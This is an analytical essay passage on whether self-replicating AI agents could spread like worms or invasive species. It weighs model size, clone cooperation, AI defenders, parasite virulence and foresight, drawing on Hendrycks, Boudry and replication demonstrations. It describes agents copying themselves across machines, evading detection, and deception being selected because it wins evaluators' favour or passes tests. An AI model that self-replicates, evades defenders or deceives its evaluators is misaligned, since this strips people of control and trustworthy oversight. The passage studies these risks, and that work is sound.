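An AI agent needs far more from its host than a worm does. A model with 27 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 54 gigabytes. Sending it over a 100-megabit-per-second connection takes about 72 minutes, whereas the Slammer worm fitted into a single packet of data. The copy then needs a powerful processor, which somebody pays for and may be watching. These requirements could well keep R, the average number of new copies each copy makes, below 1, much as a shortage of suitable habitat stops many introduced species from spreading.

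The large size of capable models offers some protection, but it will probably weaken. Compression can shrink a model to a quarter of its original size or less, and capable models are getting smaller. A lineage could also copy only its harness and rely on a shared model elsewhere, as the Toronto agents did. Each copy would then be small, but defenders could stop all of them by shutting down the model. Machines that had to build physical offspring would face a far greater obstacle. *Robot Evolution* argues that evolving robots with only animal-level intelligence could do serious harm, especially if they cooperated as ants do, but they would first need materials and factories.

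Exact copies of an AI agent share their flaws, so one fix or one legal order may stop them all. But they also have less to compete over. William Hamilton showed in 1964 that a gene for helping others can spread if the recipient's gain, multiplied by how closely the two are related, exceeds the helper's loss. Relatedness is one half between full siblings and one between clones, so a clone can benefit from helping another whenever the recipient gains more than the helper loses. The cells of a healthy body cooperate largely because they are clones, and cancer begins when some of them change.

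Identical agents might cooperate better than the parasites and hosts of Tierra did, but this would not make them helpful to people, who are not copies of them. Hendrycks expects a varied population instead, because different users want different agents and variety protects against shared failures. People could not then stop every agent with one fix, but the agents would have more reason to compete with one another.

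### Speed and AI defenders

Hendrycks estimates that computer hardware runs at least a million times faster than human neurons, so one second for a person would be like 11 days for an AI. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research quotes Steels as calling the potential speed of AI evolution "deeply alarming". But fast thinking does not speed up every step of evolution. Selection for evading detection works only as quickly as defenders detect intruders. If they take ten days to find one, a variant they would never find gains no advantage over the others during those ten days. An agent could save time by practising against a simulated defender, but only if the simulation resembled the real one.

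Defenders can use AI too. Boudry expects well-behaved AI systems to hunt down feral ones, and thinks this makes a lasting victory for feral systems unlikely. No invaded ecosystem has had help like that, but the immune system is a fair comparison because its cells share nearly all their genes with the tumours they attack. Defenders would start with advantages because they can openly use far more computers and install the same fix on all of them.

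Defenders would also work under constraints that intruders can ignore. A defender must avoid damaging the systems it protects, which the Welchia worm, written to remove Blaster, failed to do. It also often needs an owner's permission to clean a machine, and Conficker survived for years on machines whose owners did nothing. If defenders and intruders used the same model, they might also have the same blind spots. The Palisade and Toronto experiments had no active defences, so they cannot show which side AI would help more.

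### Whether parasites spare their hosts

Boudry doubts that feral AI would be an existential threat, because parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction and viruses often become milder. Such extinctions do seem rare. Even if the chytrid fungus wiped out all 90 amphibian species in the highest estimate, that would be only about 1% of the world's amphibians. But a low extinction rate across thousands of species is little comfort to someone worried about one particular host. The rate is also biased downward, because a parasite that destroys its only host disappears too, so biologists who study living parasites will mostly find those that haven't.

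Selection favours milder parasites only when harming the host too soon reduces their spread, as happened with the myxoma virus and, in a way, with WannaCry. Harming the host hindered the Witty worm and the chytrid fungus much less, because Witty had usually spread before its host crashed and the fungus can live on in other species.

An AI agent's most important host is the computer it runs on. A lineage that ruined its machines would soon run out of places to run, so selection should favour agents that keep them working. This protects the machines' owners only to the extent that the agents need people to supply electricity and repairs, so a feral lineage could do people great harm without damaging its hosts.

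Boudry also argues that malware has spread for decades without a true catastrophe because defenders learn to stop each new kind long before it infects every computer. No worm has infected every computer, but Code Red and Slammer infected most of those with the flaw each exploited. The number of such computers limited the outbreaks, and defenders caught up afterwards partly because the worms did not change. An AI agent that found a different way into each machine would face a much weaker limit. Decades of malware have not brought down the internet, as Boudry says, but most of that malware could not find new ways into computers by itself.

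Boudry acknowledges one large exception: early humans probably drove several species of large animals to extinction. He thinks the case differs because humans were uniquely intelligent, whereas feral AI would have to compete with domesticated AI. This argument depends on the domesticated systems being at least roughly as capable as the feral ones and staying on people's side. Early humans are also the only spreading population among these precedents that could plan.

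### What foresight changes

Hendrycks contrasts AI with a nuclear accident, in which radiation may spread but is not trying to. A planning agent could anticipate how people would respond. Hutchins stopped WannaCry by registering a web address, and the Slow the Spread programme misleads male moths with artificial scent. Both methods work because the worm and the moth cannot detect the trick and change their behaviour. On this view, the precedents understate the danger from AI agents, because they show the damage replicators can do without being able to anticipate countermeasures.

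Boudry and Friederich draw nearly the opposite lesson. They argue that if very intelligent systems planned their own successors, they would have no reason to submit to slow, blind selection, so we should not expect them to develop its usual products, such as an instinct to dominate. Such systems might still be dangerous, but a warning about them would have to rest on arguments other than natural selection, such as instrumental convergence, which Boudry considers weak.

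Boudry also denies that today's systems want anything in the way that animals do. An animal's drives persist across situations because they helped its ancestors leave descendants, whereas a language model pursues whatever target it currently has and does nothing unless asked. Boudry cites Eric Drexler, who points out that one AI product may call on dozens of models for brief tasks, with no lasting entity behind them. Boudry considers the deceptive text that models sometimes write only an imitation of human deception, because a model's future copies do not depend on whether it fools anyone.

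That last claim is the most doubtful. Developers decide which AI models to keep partly by their test results, and in Harris's model, deception spreads if it leads human evaluators to give a system more computing power. Boudry answers that laboratories retrain models that deceive, and that scores on tests of good behaviour have been rising. Such retraining selects against deception that people detect. Rising scores could mean that models have become more honest, better at passing the tests, or both.

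A lineage also doesn't need wants of its own to spread. In the Palisade demonstration, a person supplied the goal in a single prompt, and the agents worked out how to reach each new machine. They combined a worm's fixed instruction with a problem-solving ability that no worm has had, so Boudry's doubts about whether AI has drives do not apply to this case.

Foresight could also hold a population back. A tumour cannot stop growing to save its host, but an agent could see the danger and decline to copy itself, as some models did when they refused Palisade's instructions. But restraint in most agents may not be enough. Suppose that 99 out of 100 agents refuse to copy themselves, and the other starts a line of copies that doubles in number every week. After ten weeks, that line has 1,024 agents if nobody removes any, and the 99 still have no copies. If willingness to copy passes from an agent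 to its copies, for example in a prompt, selection will favour that willingness even among agents that can plan.
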